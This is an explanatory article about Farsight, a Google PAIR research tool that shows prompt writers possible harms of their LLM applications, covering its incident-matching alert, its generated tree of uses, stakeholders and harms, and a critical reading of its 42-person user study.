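# Farsight: a tool that shows possible harms of an AI application while its prompt is being written

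## Why prompt writers needed help to foresee harm

Farsight is an open-source research tool that shows people what harm an AI application might do while they are still writing its prompt. Zijie J. Wang, then a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, was its lead architect and worked on it in the summer of 2023 as an intern with PAIR, Google's People + AI Research group, according to Georgia Tech's *New Tool Teaches Responsible AI Practices When Using Large Language Models* (2024). Wang wrote the paper with Chinmay Kulkarni, Lauren Wilcox, Michael Terry and Michael Madaio, and the team presented it in May 2024 at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. The paper, *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), places the tool within responsible AI, the practice of finding and reducing the harm that AI systems may do to people and society. Most earlier work in that field was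 meant for machine learning specialists, while Farsight is meant for prompt writers, a larger and more varied group that hardly existed a few years before.

### Who writes prompts

A large language model (LLM) is a model that has learned from text to produce text in response to written instructions. Those instructions, often with a few examples, are the prompt. *PromptMaker* (Jiang, Olson and colleagues, 2022) describes a prompt that lists a few English phrases with their French translations and ends with an English phrase alone. The model continues the pattern and supplies the French. The person who wrote the prompt has made a simple translator without writing code or collecting training data.

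Jiang and colleagues, all at Google, studied how prompting changed the work of eleven people at the company. Eight of them, mostly designers, took part in a three-week sprint in August 2021 to turn product ideas into prompts. The other three were front-end engineers who had worked this way for several months. One participant sketched an idea in 20 minutes, and another said the work went "maybe four times as fast". Prompting saved time partly because designers no longer had to find a machine learning engineer and persuade that person to build their idea. They welcomed this, but skipping that conversation presumably also removed one occasion for somebody to ask who might get hurt.

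Wang and colleagues use the name AI prototyper for anyone who builds a trial AI application by writing prompts. AI prototypers include designers, writers, lawyers and everyday users, many without training in computer science, let alone in responsible AI. *The role of large language models in UI/UX design* (2025), a review of 38 studies, describes prompting as a near-universal way of working with LLMs in interface design. But Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny can't prompt*, call prompt-based interactions brittle, and a beginner struggling to make a prompt work has little attention left for its consequences.

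The effects of an LLM application are hard to predict. Developers usually train a conventional machine learning model for one task, whereas an LLM can summarise, classify, translate and answer questions, and people keep discovering other things it can do. Even a narrow prompt can have very different uses. A tourist could use an English-to-French translation prompt to read a menu, and a clinic could use the same prompt to write instructions for a patient. Prompt writers also often have no finished product to look at. *PromptInfuser* (2023) describes designers who worked on the prompt and the user interface separately and had to imagine how the two would fit together.

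According to Georgia Tech, Wang's example of what can go wrong is two lawyers who used ChatGPT to write a legal brief. The model invented six case citations, and a US judge sanctioned the lawyers. They had not built an application, so this is not strictly a case of careless prototyping. But it shows that a general-purpose model can cause trouble when people use it for a task it wasn't specifically designed for, in a profession where errors have consequences.

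Experts also struggle to foresee harm. NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, began requiring authors to describe the possible negative effects of their work. Wang and colleagues review studies of these statements, which found that authors repeatedly wrote about the same few topics, such as privacy and bias, and often gave no specifics or strategy for reducing the harm.

### What was available in 2023

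Harm envisioning means listing whom a planned application might harm, and how, before its release. Written methods for doing this existed well before Farsight. Wang and colleagues identified two of them, a procedure and a vocabulary, as the most recent and representative.

The procedure is Microsoft's Harm Modeling, which a worksheet sets out in steps. A team first defines what problem the technology solves and for whom. The team then describes the uses and their context, considers the stakeholders (both those who will interact with the technology and those it will affect), and assesses how the technology could harm people. In the final column, the team writes how to build the technology to prevent that harm. Wang and colleagues left this last step out of Farsight because they saw reducing the harms of LLM applications as a still-open research question.

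Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* adds detail. Its stakeholders include project sponsors, builders, bystanders, future generations and historic buildings, with a separate category for marginalised populations. It also supplies sentence patterns for intended use, unintended use, system error and misuse. For the translator, the system error pattern might produce "If the translator failed when a clinic used it for dosage instructions, patients could take the wrong dose." The pattern is useful because the writer has to name a use, a person and an injury to complete it.

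Harm Modeling is hard, however, for someone trying out a prompt alone for an afternoon, without colleagues or practice. Microsoft says that one person can do the exercise but that it works best as a collaboration among developers, data scientists, designers, user researchers and business decision-makers. Its *Responsible innovation* calls the work "more of an art than science" and adds that it takes practice.

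The vocabulary for harms comes from *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022). Shelby, Rismani and colleagues coded the descriptions of harm in 172 articles and frameworks and sorted them into five themes with 20 sub-types.

| Theme | What goes wrong | Sub-types |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system repeats beliefs that rank some social groups below others | Stereotyping, demeaning, erasing or alienating social groups; denying people the chance to identify themselves; treating social categories as natural and fixed |
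| Allocative | A system withholds resources or opportunities from some groups | Opportunity loss; economic loss |
| Quality of service | A system works worse for some groups | Alienation; increased labour; loss of service or benefit |
| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people or communities | Loss of agency or control; technology-facilitated violence; diminished health and well-being; privacy violations |
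| Societal | A system damages institutions, knowledge or the environment at large scale | Information harms; cultural harms; political and civic harms; socio-economic harms; environmental harms |

Some of these categories are obvious, but a list is more useful for the ones that most people would not think of. "Increased labour", for instance, covers the extra effort some people must make before a product works for them. Shelby and colleagues cite research on speech recognition with a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. People whom the system misrecognizes more often end up changing how they talk. An engineer who looks only at average accuracy will miss this extra effort.

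Shelby and colleagues had in mind a reader who knows very little about harms. They acknowledged that their sources are mostly academic, largely reflect Eurocentric worldviews, and leave out the work of community advocates. They also acknowledged that a list of harms meant to broaden readers' thinking can narrow it by drawing attention away from harms not on the list.

People also tend not to open such documents. Wang told Georgia Tech that many prototypers find workshops and online videos tedious, and that most lack the time and incentive for them. Asked about compliance tools such as checklists, a software engineer told Wang and colleagues, "I don't use policy tools unless I have to." Earlier research that they cite suggests that some organisations actively discourage developers from looking for harms. Wang and colleagues do not measure how often anyone opens a harm taxonomy, but they did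 ask a small group of prompt writers what they do.

### The co-design study

Wang and colleagues recruited ten Google employees in the United States through internal mailing lists. All had used PromptMaker, the company's internal tool for writing prompts. Six were software engineers, two were research scientists, one a technical writer and one a program manager. Four of the ten reported expertise in responsible AI. Each participant brought a recent prompt to an hour-long session, described how they worked, and tried very early versions of Farsight on that prompt while thinking aloud. They then rated 15 design ideas, some of which they had used as rough prototypes and others they had seen only as sketches, and proposed their own.

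None of the six participants without expertise in responsible AI usually considered harms when writing prompts, while three of the four with expertise did. These numbers are very small and self-reported. Five of the six without expertise were software engineers, so the failure to consider harms was not limited to people with no technical background, who are the usual worry. Within this group, considering harms was associated with knowledge of responsible AI, not knowledge of computing. The study included no teachers or lawyers, so it provides little evidence about them.

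On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants favoured ideas that gave them material to work on. AI-generated use cases averaged 4.1, and the ability to add or edit use cases averaged 4.2. News of AI incidents (reported cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did) averaged 3.3 when the incidents related to the participant's own prompt and 2.4 when they were just the latest ones. A symbol that signals risk, which Wang and colleagues later made the entrance to the whole tool, scored 3.3. An animated assistant like Clippy, the paperclip that used to pop up in Microsoft Office, scored 2.8. With ten raters, a difference of a few tenths means nothing, and a sketch may have been harder to like than a working prototype, but the gap between 4.1 and 2.4 is hard to dismiss.

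Participants suggested sorting harms into categories, rating their severity, and letting the user's input guide what the AI generates, and the final design includes all three. It leaves out other suggestions, including a game-like reward system, live collaboration like that in Google Slides, and automatic rewriting of the prompt to address the harms found.

### Warnings that people stop seeing

People who will not go to a document could instead be warned where they already work, but computer security has used such warnings for decades, often with discouraging results. The main problem is habituation, which means that people respond less to a warning as it is repeated. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings and found that activity in the visual processing centres dropped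 dramatically after only the second exposure. In related work, Anderson, Vance and colleagues concluded that habituation results from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness.

Habituation also spreads from one message to others that resemble it. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed variants of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. They concluded that people were so used to software licence agreements that they blindly accepted dialogs that looked like them.

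In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) later measured people's brain activity and eye movements over a five-day working week. Attention to security warnings partly recovered overnight but still fell over the week. In a separate three-week field experiment, people installing phone apps heeded permission warnings less and less, but the decline was much slower when the warnings kept changing in appearance. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) reports that such slight changes increased attention and compliance by 20 percent.

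Warning fatigue also sets in when most warnings call for no action, and changing how they look would probably not fix this. Hospital staff stop reacting to alarms for the same reason, which is known in medicine as alarm fatigue. Wang and colleagues discuss it as a risk for any tool that tells people about harms without giving them a way to address those harms.

The research on security warnings applies to Farsight only by analogy. A security warning typically interrupts a task and requires a yes or no, whereas users can continue without thinking about a notice that describes who an email summariser might harm. The remedies also differ. Vance and colleagues changed how a warning looked, while Wang and colleagues planned to vary the notice's content and have users contribute something themselves.

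### The five design goals

From the interviews and the earlier research Wang and colleagues drew five goals for the tool.

1. Guide people in imagining uses. One software engineer in the co-design study explained that without knowing how people could use a tool, "it's really hard to envision what harms would be". Uses therefore come before harms, as they do in Harm Modeling.
2. Help people understand, organise and prioritise harms. The tool should tie each harm to a use and to a person it affects, and let the user categorise it and rate its severity.
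3. Fit into the way people already work, and limit habituation. This is the case for an *in situ* tool, one that sits inside the software where the work is already going on.
4. Engage people, and give them compelling examples. The technical writer in the study thought that real cases of harm from "seemingly innocuous applications" would alert people. Wang and colleagues also relied on research showing that people learn more by doing than by watching, since they wanted prototypers to become able to spot harms unaided.
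5. Keep the code open and adaptable, so that it works with different LLMs and different prompt-writing tools. This goal owes less to the participants than to the speed at which new models were appearing in 2023.

It is hard to design a tool that stays out of people's way but still gets them to think hard. A busy engineer can easily ignore a tool that is discreet enough to tolerate, and the low score for the Clippy-like assistant suggests that people dislike a more intrusive one. Wang and colleagues therefore designed Farsight in stages, with a small symbol that is always visible, a sidebar for anyone who clicks on it, and an editable tree of harms for those willing to go further.

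## How Farsight turns a prompt into warnings and a tree of harms

One prompt that Wang and colleagues later used in their study has an LLM classify a sentence as toxic or non-toxic. In the accompanying scenario, a team is developing a moderation tool for social media. The prompt contains two examples, both labeled toxic: a threat to remove someone's organs and an insult about how Walmart workers chew gum. The model must then label a third sentence, which says that a certain man is not living proof that gay conversion therapy works. The researchers deliberately left out non-toxic examples so that the model would wrongly label this sentence toxic and participants would have something to fix. From this prompt, Farsight generates uses that involve police, soldiers and scammers, none of whom the prompt mentions.

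### The Alert Symbol

The Alert Symbol sits on top of the prompt-writing tool and updates every time the user runs the prompt. It has three increasingly eye-catching styles: neutral, caution and warning. Wang and colleagues regard measuring the social risk of an LLM application as an open research problem, so they use the prompt's similarity to news reports of past AI failures as a stand-in for risk.

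The reports come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news articles about AI failures and harms that a community of contributors curates. Farsight used 3,474 of them. An LLM turns each report into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar content lie close together. The embeddings here are 768 numbers long. The LLM does the same with the prompt, and Farsight then calculates the cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding *p* and the embedding *r* of each report:

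similarity(*p*, *r*) = (*p* · *r*) / (‖*p*‖ × ‖*r*‖)

The top half is the first number in *p* times the first in *r*, plus the second times the second, and so on. The bottom half is the product of the two embeddings' lengths, and dividing by it means that only their directions count. If embeddings had just two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (1, 0) would have a similarity of 0.6.

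Farsight labels a report irrelevant if its similarity to the prompt is below 0.69, remotely relevant between 0.69 and 0.75, and moderately relevant, the strongest label, above that. The symbol shows the number of remotely relevant reports in an orange circle and moderately relevant ones in a red circle. The paper calls the measure cosine distance, which is normally smaller for closer matches. But it treats higher numbers as more relevant, so the cut-offs must refer to cosine similarity.

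To set the cut-offs, Wang and colleagues took 1,000 random prompts that people had written inside Google and found the best-matching report for each. They put the lower cut-off at the point that 20% of these best matches fell below, and the upper one at the 70% point. This determines how often the alert goes off:

| Best match for the prompt | Share of the 1,000 prompts | What the symbol counts |
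|---|---|---|
| Below 0.69 | 20% | No reports |
| 0.69 to 0.75 | 50% | Remotely relevant reports only |
| Above 0.75 | 30% | At least one moderately relevant report |

About 80% of these prompts would therefore have at least one flagged report. That share depends on the choice of percentiles, not on how dangerous the prompts were. The same procedure would have flagged about 800 of the 1,000 prompts whether all of them were harmless or all were dangerous. The alert thus measures how closely a prompt resembles reported cases, not how risky it is. Half of the best matches fall within a band only 0.06 wide, so slightly rewording a prompt could presumably change its label.

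An alert that appears for four in five prompts is also poorly suited to preventing warning fatigue, one of the problems Farsight was designed to address. It helps somewhat that the symbol is more prominent for some prompts than for others, and that anyone who installs the tool can change the cut-offs. But a prompt contains only part of the information needed to judge risk. A hobby forum and a police force using the same toxicity classifier would see the same numbers in the circles, even if their risks differed.

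### The incident reports

Clicking the symbol opens the Awareness Sidebar along one edge of the window. Its upper half, the Incident Panel, lists up to 30 of the flagged reports, with the most similar first. Each has a headline that links to the original article and a thumbnail whose colour shows Farsight's relevance rating. A second tab lists the latest reports, whatever the prompt is about.

The panel can only show incidents that the database has collected. The database relies on public media reports, so it probably undercounts incidents, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*. Its contents also depend on where its editors look. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes targeted searches of Balkan and other southeastern European news for cases that the database had missed. A prompt may therefore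 get a neutral symbol only because the relevant problems mostly occur in places with little press coverage.

The database has grown considerably since Wang and colleagues built the tool. It added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, bringing its numbering to Incident 1618 (Atherton, 2026). This number can't be compared with Farsight's 3,474, which counts news reports, because one incident can have several reports. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the incidents recorded in the ten months to October 2025 already exceeded the total for 2024. As people add reports, the best match for any prompt can only stay the same or get closer, so with fixed cut-offs the share of prompts that the alert flags can only stay the same or go up.

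A report can also be close to a prompt in subject but of little use. Wang and colleagues illustrate their tool with an invented English teacher, Rosa, who writes a prompt to give feedback on students' essays. The panel shows articles about AI in education, but most are about students who use AI to cheat. Rosa needs to know what happens when teachers use it to mark essays.

Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, tested whether another method can find relevant incidents better than text similarity does. Their system starts from a description of an AI product, not a prompt, and searches a different public collection of incidents, AIAAIC. GPT-4o, an LLM, describes every product and incident by the same eight features, including the type of technology, the field of application, the target users and the kind of output. A trained ranking model then adds up the weights of the features on which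 the product and the incident match, plus a weighted text similarity, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The baseline ranks incidents by the cosine similarity of embeddings alone, which is the principle behind Farsight's panel.

For 50 products that were not in the training data, Tang and colleagues compared the top five incidents chosen by the feature-based ranking model with those chosen by text similarity, position by position. The methods chose the same incident in four cases, which left 246 comparisons. GPT-4o, which was not told which method had chosen each incident, judged the ranking model's choice more relevant in 212 of them, or 86%. For an email marketing tool, for example, the ranking model found a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while text similarity found one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge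 to a user. The ranking model also did better in 128 of 150 comparisons for products that appeared after the training period.

GPT-4o sometimes rated the case found by text similarity above the ranking model's choice. For a platform that helps companies make urgent decisions, text similarity found a case of automated denials of insurance cover for medical care, while the ranking model chose one about ChatGPT collecting conversations as training data. GPT-4o rated the insurance case as closer to what the platform does.

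These results count against Farsight's method, but only indirectly. Tang and colleagues did not test Farsight, and their baseline used a different embedding model, Sentence-BERT, and different incidents. The more serious problem is that GPT-4o judged the comparisons after rating the relevance of the 50,000 product-incident pairs used to train and validate the ranking model. The ranking model, unlike the baseline, had therefore been trained to match GPT-4o's ratings. As a check, one of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons by the same criteria and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. This makes it less likely that the preference was a quirk of GPT-4o, though a judge from outside the team would have been more convincing. The comparisons also do not show whether the preferred incidents would help anyone.

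Still, text similarity alone is probably not the best way to choose the reports. Farsight searches for incidents using only the prompt, even though its sidebar lists possible uses of the prompt, which would supply some of the missing information. A search for reports about police use of text classifiers might find cases that a search with the toxicity prompt misses.

### The generated uses

The lower half of the sidebar, the Use Case Panel, depends on an LLM's guesses about the future instead of on past cases. Each entry is a sentence about who could use the application and for what, with one possible harm underneath. The LLM also sorts the uses into three categories, which Wang and colleagues took from Microsoft's guide to assessing the impact of AI systems. Intended uses are those the developer has in mind, high-stakes uses occur in fields such as medicine, finance and law, and misuse means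 that someone sets out to do harm. The panel opens on a mixed tab with one use from each category. Wang and colleagues published a set of uses that Farsight generated for the toxicity classifier:

| Category | Generated uses |
|---|---|
| Intended | Online moderators use it on social media; customer service agents identify abusive customers |
| High-stakes | Law enforcement identifies potential terrorists; the military identifies potential insurgents |
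| Misuse | Hate groups identify potential recruits; scammers identify potential victims |

The hate group example is clever because a classifier that finds hateful posts for a moderator to remove also finds the people who wrote them, and a recruiter could want a list of them. It is harder to see why a scammer would look for victims by checking whether their messages are toxic. The panel presents both uses in the same way, so the user has to notice that one is more plausible.

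The categories are also rough. Customer service counts as an intended use here, although the team in the scenario is building a tool for social media. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the right category can depend on a country's laws and on the context in which someone develops and deploys an application.

### The tree of harms

A button in the sidebar opens the Harm Envisioner, a window over the prompt-writing tool. The user is first asked to correct an LLM's summary of the prompt, shown in a text box. This summary becomes the root of the tree, so everything below depends on it. A moderator for a children's game could make the summary more specific and would presumably get more specific harms.

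The tree has at most four layers, in the same order as Harm Modeling: the summary, the uses, the stakeholders for each use and the harms for each stakeholder. At first only the uses appear. Clicking on a use makes the LLM generate its stakeholders, and clicking on a stakeholder makes it generate the harms. By default there are six uses, two from each category, with five stakeholders per use and one harm per stakeholder. A user who opens every branch therefore gets 30 harms and can ask for more.

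The law enforcement use shows what a full branch looks like. Wang and colleagues list three harms for each of its stakeholders, of which the table gives one:

| Stakeholder | Farsight's label | A generated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement | Direct | Officers arrest or detain innocent people because of the classifier's labels |
| Potential terrorists | Direct | Misclassifications lead police to target them unfairly |
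| Victims of terrorism | Direct | They feel that society does not hear them |
| Civil rights groups | Indirect | They spend time and resources fighting false positives |
| People falsely identified as potential terrorists | Indirect | They lose jobs, housing or other opportunities |

The last row is probably the most valuable, since someone trying to get a model to label three sentences correctly is unlikely to think of a stranger who loses a home because of a false positive. The tree also makes the reasoning easy to check. The path runs from the classifier to the police, then to the wrongly identified person, then to the lost home, so a reader who disagrees can find the step that seems wrong.

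The labels in the middle column are less convincing. An indirect stakeholder is someone who is affected by an application without using it. Of the five stakeholders, only the police would use this application, so the potential terrorists and the victims of terrorism are indirect stakeholders too.

Other parts of the output have similar weaknesses. The full list for the toxicity classifier contains 90 harms, and in eight of them somebody "may feel frustrated or anxious". Several describe harm from offensive "AI-generated content", although the classifier only outputs a label. Some entries also confuse the person who suffers a harm with the person who causes it. For example, one harm listed for scammers is that they may be able to increase their profits, which would harm other people.

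Wang and colleagues rely on the user to correct such mistakes. Users can rewrite, delete or add entries at any layer of the tree. After rewriting an entry, they can have the LLM regenerate everything beneath it, including the harms. If a user replaced "customer service agents" with "teachers" and regenerated the entries below, the LLM would replace the customers with new stakeholders, presumably including pupils and parents.

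The LLM also assigns each harm to one of the five themes in the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues, and the user can choose a different theme from a menu. A lost job would probably count as an allocative harm, and surveillance of innocent people as an interpersonal one. Users can then rate how severe each harm is. Wang and colleagues don't describe a similar rating for likelihood, so the tree doesn't show that moderators are far more likely than an army to use this classifier.

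Empty entries contain a question about a type of harm, such as "increased labor?", and Farsight changes the type at random intervals. In the story about Rosa, she reads this question and realises that checking the AI's feedback could take longer than marking the essays herself. For the toxicity classifier, the same question could lead someone to think of moderators who must review every wrongly flagged post. Each question gives only a category from the taxonomy, so the user has to supply the harm. These questions come closer than any other part of the tool to teaching people to find harms unaided.

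Finally, the user can export the whole tree in Markdown, a plain text format that people can paste into most documents. Rosa decides that the harms outweigh the convenience, stops work on her application, and takes the file to her colleagues. Farsight cannot send the harms to a reviewer or check whether anyone has acted on them.

### The software and its upkeep

Wang and colleagues used PaLM 2, a Google model, for the version in their paper because the public could access it for free. Developers can substitute another LLM by changing the address to which Farsight sends its requests, and the team's online demo uses Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5. Switching models works well for generating uses and harms but is more complicated for the alert. A different embedding model can give different similarities for the same texts, and 0.69 and 0.75 would then no longer correspond to the 20% and 70% points.

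The team released Farsight under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others reuse and change the code. A Chrome extension adds it to Google AI Studio, Google's website for writing and testing prompts. A Python package adds it to computational notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results, and has separate commands for the symbol, the sidebar and the tree. Developers of other web-based prompting tools can add the same parts to their own pages with a JavaScript package.

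There is little sign that anyone still maintains Farsight. In late 2024 Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, listed the last code change as 11 March 2024. Wang and colleagues last updated the Chrome extension on the same day, and in August 2026 the Chrome Web Store listed seven users. The real number may be a little higher, since the instructions tell people to install the extension by hand. Wang and colleagues released version 0.1.6 of the Python package in February 2024, and its download page has nothing newer. The JavaScript package had 35 downloads in one month in early 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms' *@xiaohk/farsight*. The code is still available, but anyone relying on it now would need to check that Farsight's models still respond, add more than two years of incident reports and calculate new cut-offs.

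## What the study of 42 prompt writers found

Wang and colleagues ran a study with 42 Google employees in the United States to test whether Farsight makes people better at foreseeing harm. All the participants had experience writing prompts. Half were software engineers, nine were product managers, and the rest included linguists, AI researchers and a marketing specialist. On average, they rated their experience with responsible AI at 2.55 out of 5, so most were not specialists in it.

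### How the study worked

The study compared three tools: the full version of Farsight, Farsight Lite and the Envisioning Guide. Farsight Lite had the alert and the sidebar but not the editable tree. The Envisioning Guide was a Google Doc that combined Microsoft's Harm Modeling with the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues. Each participant met one-on-one with a researcher, nearly always by video call, and listed harms for three or four AI features while thinking aloud.

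| Task | AI feature | Help | Time limit | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email summariser | None | 10 minutes | 42 |
| 2 | Toxicity classifier | One of the three tools | 25 minutes | 42 (14 per tool) |
| 3 | Article summariser | None | 10 minutes | 42 |
| 4 | Maths tutor | A different tool | 25 minutes | 28 |

For every harm, participants wrote down who could suffer it and how. The difference between tasks 1 and 3 indicates how much better people became at finding harms unaided. The researchers replaced the email summariser with an article summariser so that nobody could repeat the first list. Tasks 2 and 4 show how much people produced with a tool.

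The researchers divided the participants into six groups of seven. One group used only Farsight and another used only Farsight Lite, both in 60-minute sessions. The other four groups had 90-minute sessions and used both the Guide and one version of Farsight; two of these groups started with the Guide. The researchers assigned participants at random, except that they took account of how long each person was available. Everyone who started with the Guide was therefore in a 90-minute session, compared with half of those who started with either version of Farsight. This departure from purely random assignment probably matters little.

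### Harms that people found on their own

After using either version of Farsight, people listed more harms unaided than they had before. After using the Guide, they did not.

| Tool used in task 2 | Average change in unaided harms | p | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 | 0.0028 | 1.21 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 | 0.0003 | 1.27 |
| Envisioning Guide | −0.14 | – | – |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the true average change were zero. Cohen's d is the size of the change in standard deviations, and Wang and colleagues describe values above 1.2 as very large.

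However, these tests compare each group with its own starting point, and the researchers report no test comparing the changes between groups. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, explain why this is a problem. In one of their examples, a trial of an anti-ageing cream, wrinkles improved significantly among people who used the cream (p = 0.013) but not among those who used a placebo (p = 0.11). The trial's researchers concluded that the cream worked, although the difference between the two groups was not significant.

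With three groups, such a mixed result can be likely even if all the treatments work equally well. If each group has a probability *P* of showing a significant change, the probability that at least one group does and at least one does not is 3*P*(1 − *P*), which reaches 75% when *P* is one half. A significant gain with Farsight and none with the Guide therefore does not establish that Farsight teaches people more than the Guide does.

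A direct test might still have favoured Farsight. The average changes for Farsight and Farsight Lite exceeded the Guide's by 2.56 and 3.14 harms, which is a lot for a ten-minute task. The result would depend on how much the changes varied within the Guide group, where three outliers listed fewer harms than before. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Guide was so demanding that these three had less energy left for the last list. If they are right, part of Farsight's advantage comes from the Guide tiring people out rather than from what people learned from Farsight.

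A fourth group that worked on the toxicity classifier without any tool would have helped to settle this. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) included a group without help in two experiments with 1,100 participants in total. In one experiment, people had two minutes to think of unusual uses for an everyday object such as a tyre. Some received a list of ideas from GPT-4o, some received strategies for finding their own, and some had no help. After three rounds and a minute of playing Snake, everyone tried a new object without help. Those who had earlier received help from the LLM produced no more ideas than those who had not, and their ideas were no more original and in some cases less so.

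Farsight may succeed where these aids failed. Finding harms is a more specific skill than finding odd uses for a tyre, and Farsight's sequence of uses, stakeholders and harms applies to almost any application. But the strategies Kumar and colleagues gave people were also meant to carry over to new objects, and they did not help. The gain that Wang's team found needs to be tested again, with a comparison group that gets no tool.

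### How participants' reasoning changed

The number of harms listed is a crude measure, because splitting one harm into two raises the count. Wang and colleagues therefore also studied transcripts of what participants said as they worked, and identified six patterns of reasoning. A participant could show more than one.

| Pattern | What the participant does | Change between tasks 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
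| Failure-mode-driven | Starts from a technical fault, such as a wrong summary or insecure data storage | Most people's approach at the start |
| Usage-driven | Starts from who would use the feature and in what situation | Rose with all three tools, most with Farsight |
| High-stakes uses | Considers medicine, finance or law | Rose with all three tools, slightly more with the Guide than with Farsight Lite |
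| Misuses | Considers scammers, hackers and others who intend harm | Rose more with both versions of Farsight than with the Guide |
| Indirect stakeholders | Considers people who do not use the feature, such as those mentioned in a summarised text | Rose with all three tools, most with Farsight |
| Cascading harms | Follows one harm to the next, or considers harm that occurs when the feature works as intended | Rose most with Farsight and least with the Guide |

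Lost productivity that leads to lost money is a cascading harm. A student cheating with an article summariser is another, because the summariser has to work properly for the student to cheat with it. People who look only for faults in the summariser will miss that harm.

Participants' accounts were consistent with this. One described starting from "a very engineering or a very broad feature perspective" and later thinking about the people the product affected. Another first focused on protecting the AI company and then turned to its users. Several said they had adopted Farsight's order of considering uses, then stakeholders, then harms, or its division of uses into intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuses.

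The full version's stronger effect on indirect stakeholders may come from its tree, which often surprised people with stakeholders they had not thought of. Farsight Lite shows only one stakeholder for each use, always a direct one. However, noticeably more people in the Farsight Lite group had considered indirect stakeholders before they used any tool, which left less room for an increase. The researchers report no significance tests for the six patterns, and with 14 people per tool, one or two could change the order of the tools.

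The Guide also changed how its users searched for harms, even though its score was −0.14 and their lists did not get longer. Some began to follow its steps or to think more about under-represented groups, and many described the taxonomy as a "mental checklist".

### Harms found with a tool in hand

Participants listed about four more harms while using either version of Farsight than while using the Guide (p = 0.0018 for Farsight and 0.0034 for Farsight Lite). This comparison has a better design than the unaided one because each participant used both of the tools being compared. Fourteen people used Farsight and the Guide, half of them in each order, and another 14 did the same with Farsight Lite and the Guide.

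But the LLM did much of the writing for Farsight users. They could export the harms it generated and keep the ones they agreed with and would report to colleagues and managers, whereas Guide users had to think of every harm themselves. Wang and colleagues counted only the harms that people kept, but they do not say how many of these the LLM had written. The result therefore concerns what a person and an LLM produce together, which may be enough for a team that only wants a long list to discuss.

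People were not always strict about which harms they kept. One harm that someone kept was that social media users "may feel frustrated or anxious" about the classifier's accuracy, the kind of filler that recurs throughout Farsight's output. Another was that scammers might use the classifier to find victims, which three raters considered unlikely.

Other participants used the generated harms as a starting point. One person combined two of the uses generated for the toxicity classifier to suggest that moderators might receive death threats from hate groups who feel censored. Another read that a human resources department might unfairly reject job applicants the classifier had labelled toxic. This person added that the company's efforts to hire a more diverse staff would suffer, because the classifier was more likely to misjudge under-represented groups.

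Participants also disagreed about what counts as harm. For the maths tutor, the LLM suggested that students without the app might feel left behind. Some thought this was an important effect, while others objected to blaming an application for harm to people who don't use it. They were also divided over whether scammers would use a maths tutor to explain investment schemes to their victims. One participant found even wrong suggestions useful for thinking about who else might use the tool.

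Later studies make it easier to separate the LLM's contribution from the user's. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) studied teams that could ask an AI tool for help, and found that fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. *Privy* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) randomly gave 24 practitioners either an LLM-based tool or a worksheet with the same steps. It asked each person for exactly three privacy risks, so neither group could gain an advantage by listing more. Privacy experts who did not know which tool people had used rated the LLM group's risks higher on 6-point scales for relevance (5.09 against 4.06) and severity (5.46 against 4.49). This supports the idea that an LLM adds something beyond a good procedure, at least for privacy and while people are using it.

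### What participants thought of the tools

The 28 people who used two tools also rated them. They rated both versions of Farsight significantly easier to use than the Guide, the full version significantly more helpful, and Farsight Lite significantly more enjoyable. Wang and colleagues compared the ratings with the Mann–Whitney test, which is meant for separate groups of people. Because each person had rated both tools, a paired test would have been more suitable. Participants may also have guessed which tool the researchers had built and rated it higher out of politeness, and no statistical test can correct for that.

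The tree was especially popular, and one participant said it matched how they pictured the problem. The incident panel scored lower than the other features, though still favourably. Some people did not want to spend time reading news articles, and others found the incidents irrelevant. The maths tutor prompt, for example, brought up general articles about chatbots inventing facts. Ranking incidents by explicit features of the product, as Tang and colleagues do, might have turned up cases closer to a maths tutor. In workshops run by Govers and colleagues, participants assessing a companion chatbot valued a similar feature that showed them real cases of romance fraud. The lower score for Farsight's panel may therefore have more to do with the choice of incidents than with the idea of showing them.

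### Farsight compared with Farsight Lite

The study's figures do not support Wang and colleagues' claim that the full version was more effective than Farsight Lite "across all measures", an advantage they attribute to the greater control it gives users. The number of harms people identified unaided rose by 3.00 after they used Farsight Lite and by 2.42 after they used the full version, and the effect size was also slightly larger for Farsight Lite. While using the tools, people identified about four more harms with either version than with the Guide. The researchers report no direct test between the two versions, so these figures do not show that Farsight Lite is better either.

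The main argument for the tree is the kinds of harm people thought of afterwards, especially harms to indirect stakeholders and cascading harms. Prompt writers would otherwise easily miss these, so the tree may be worth the extra effort. But someone who only opens the sidebar might get much of the benefit.

### Seven raters who seldom agreed

To check whether the additional harms were trivial or far-fetched, seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, rated the harms. Participants had produced 989, of which 895 were unique. Three raters scored each one from 1 to 4 for likelihood and severity. Average likelihood and average severity did not change significantly between the two unaided tasks or differ significantly between the tools. Wang and colleagues conclude that people found more harms of the same quality.

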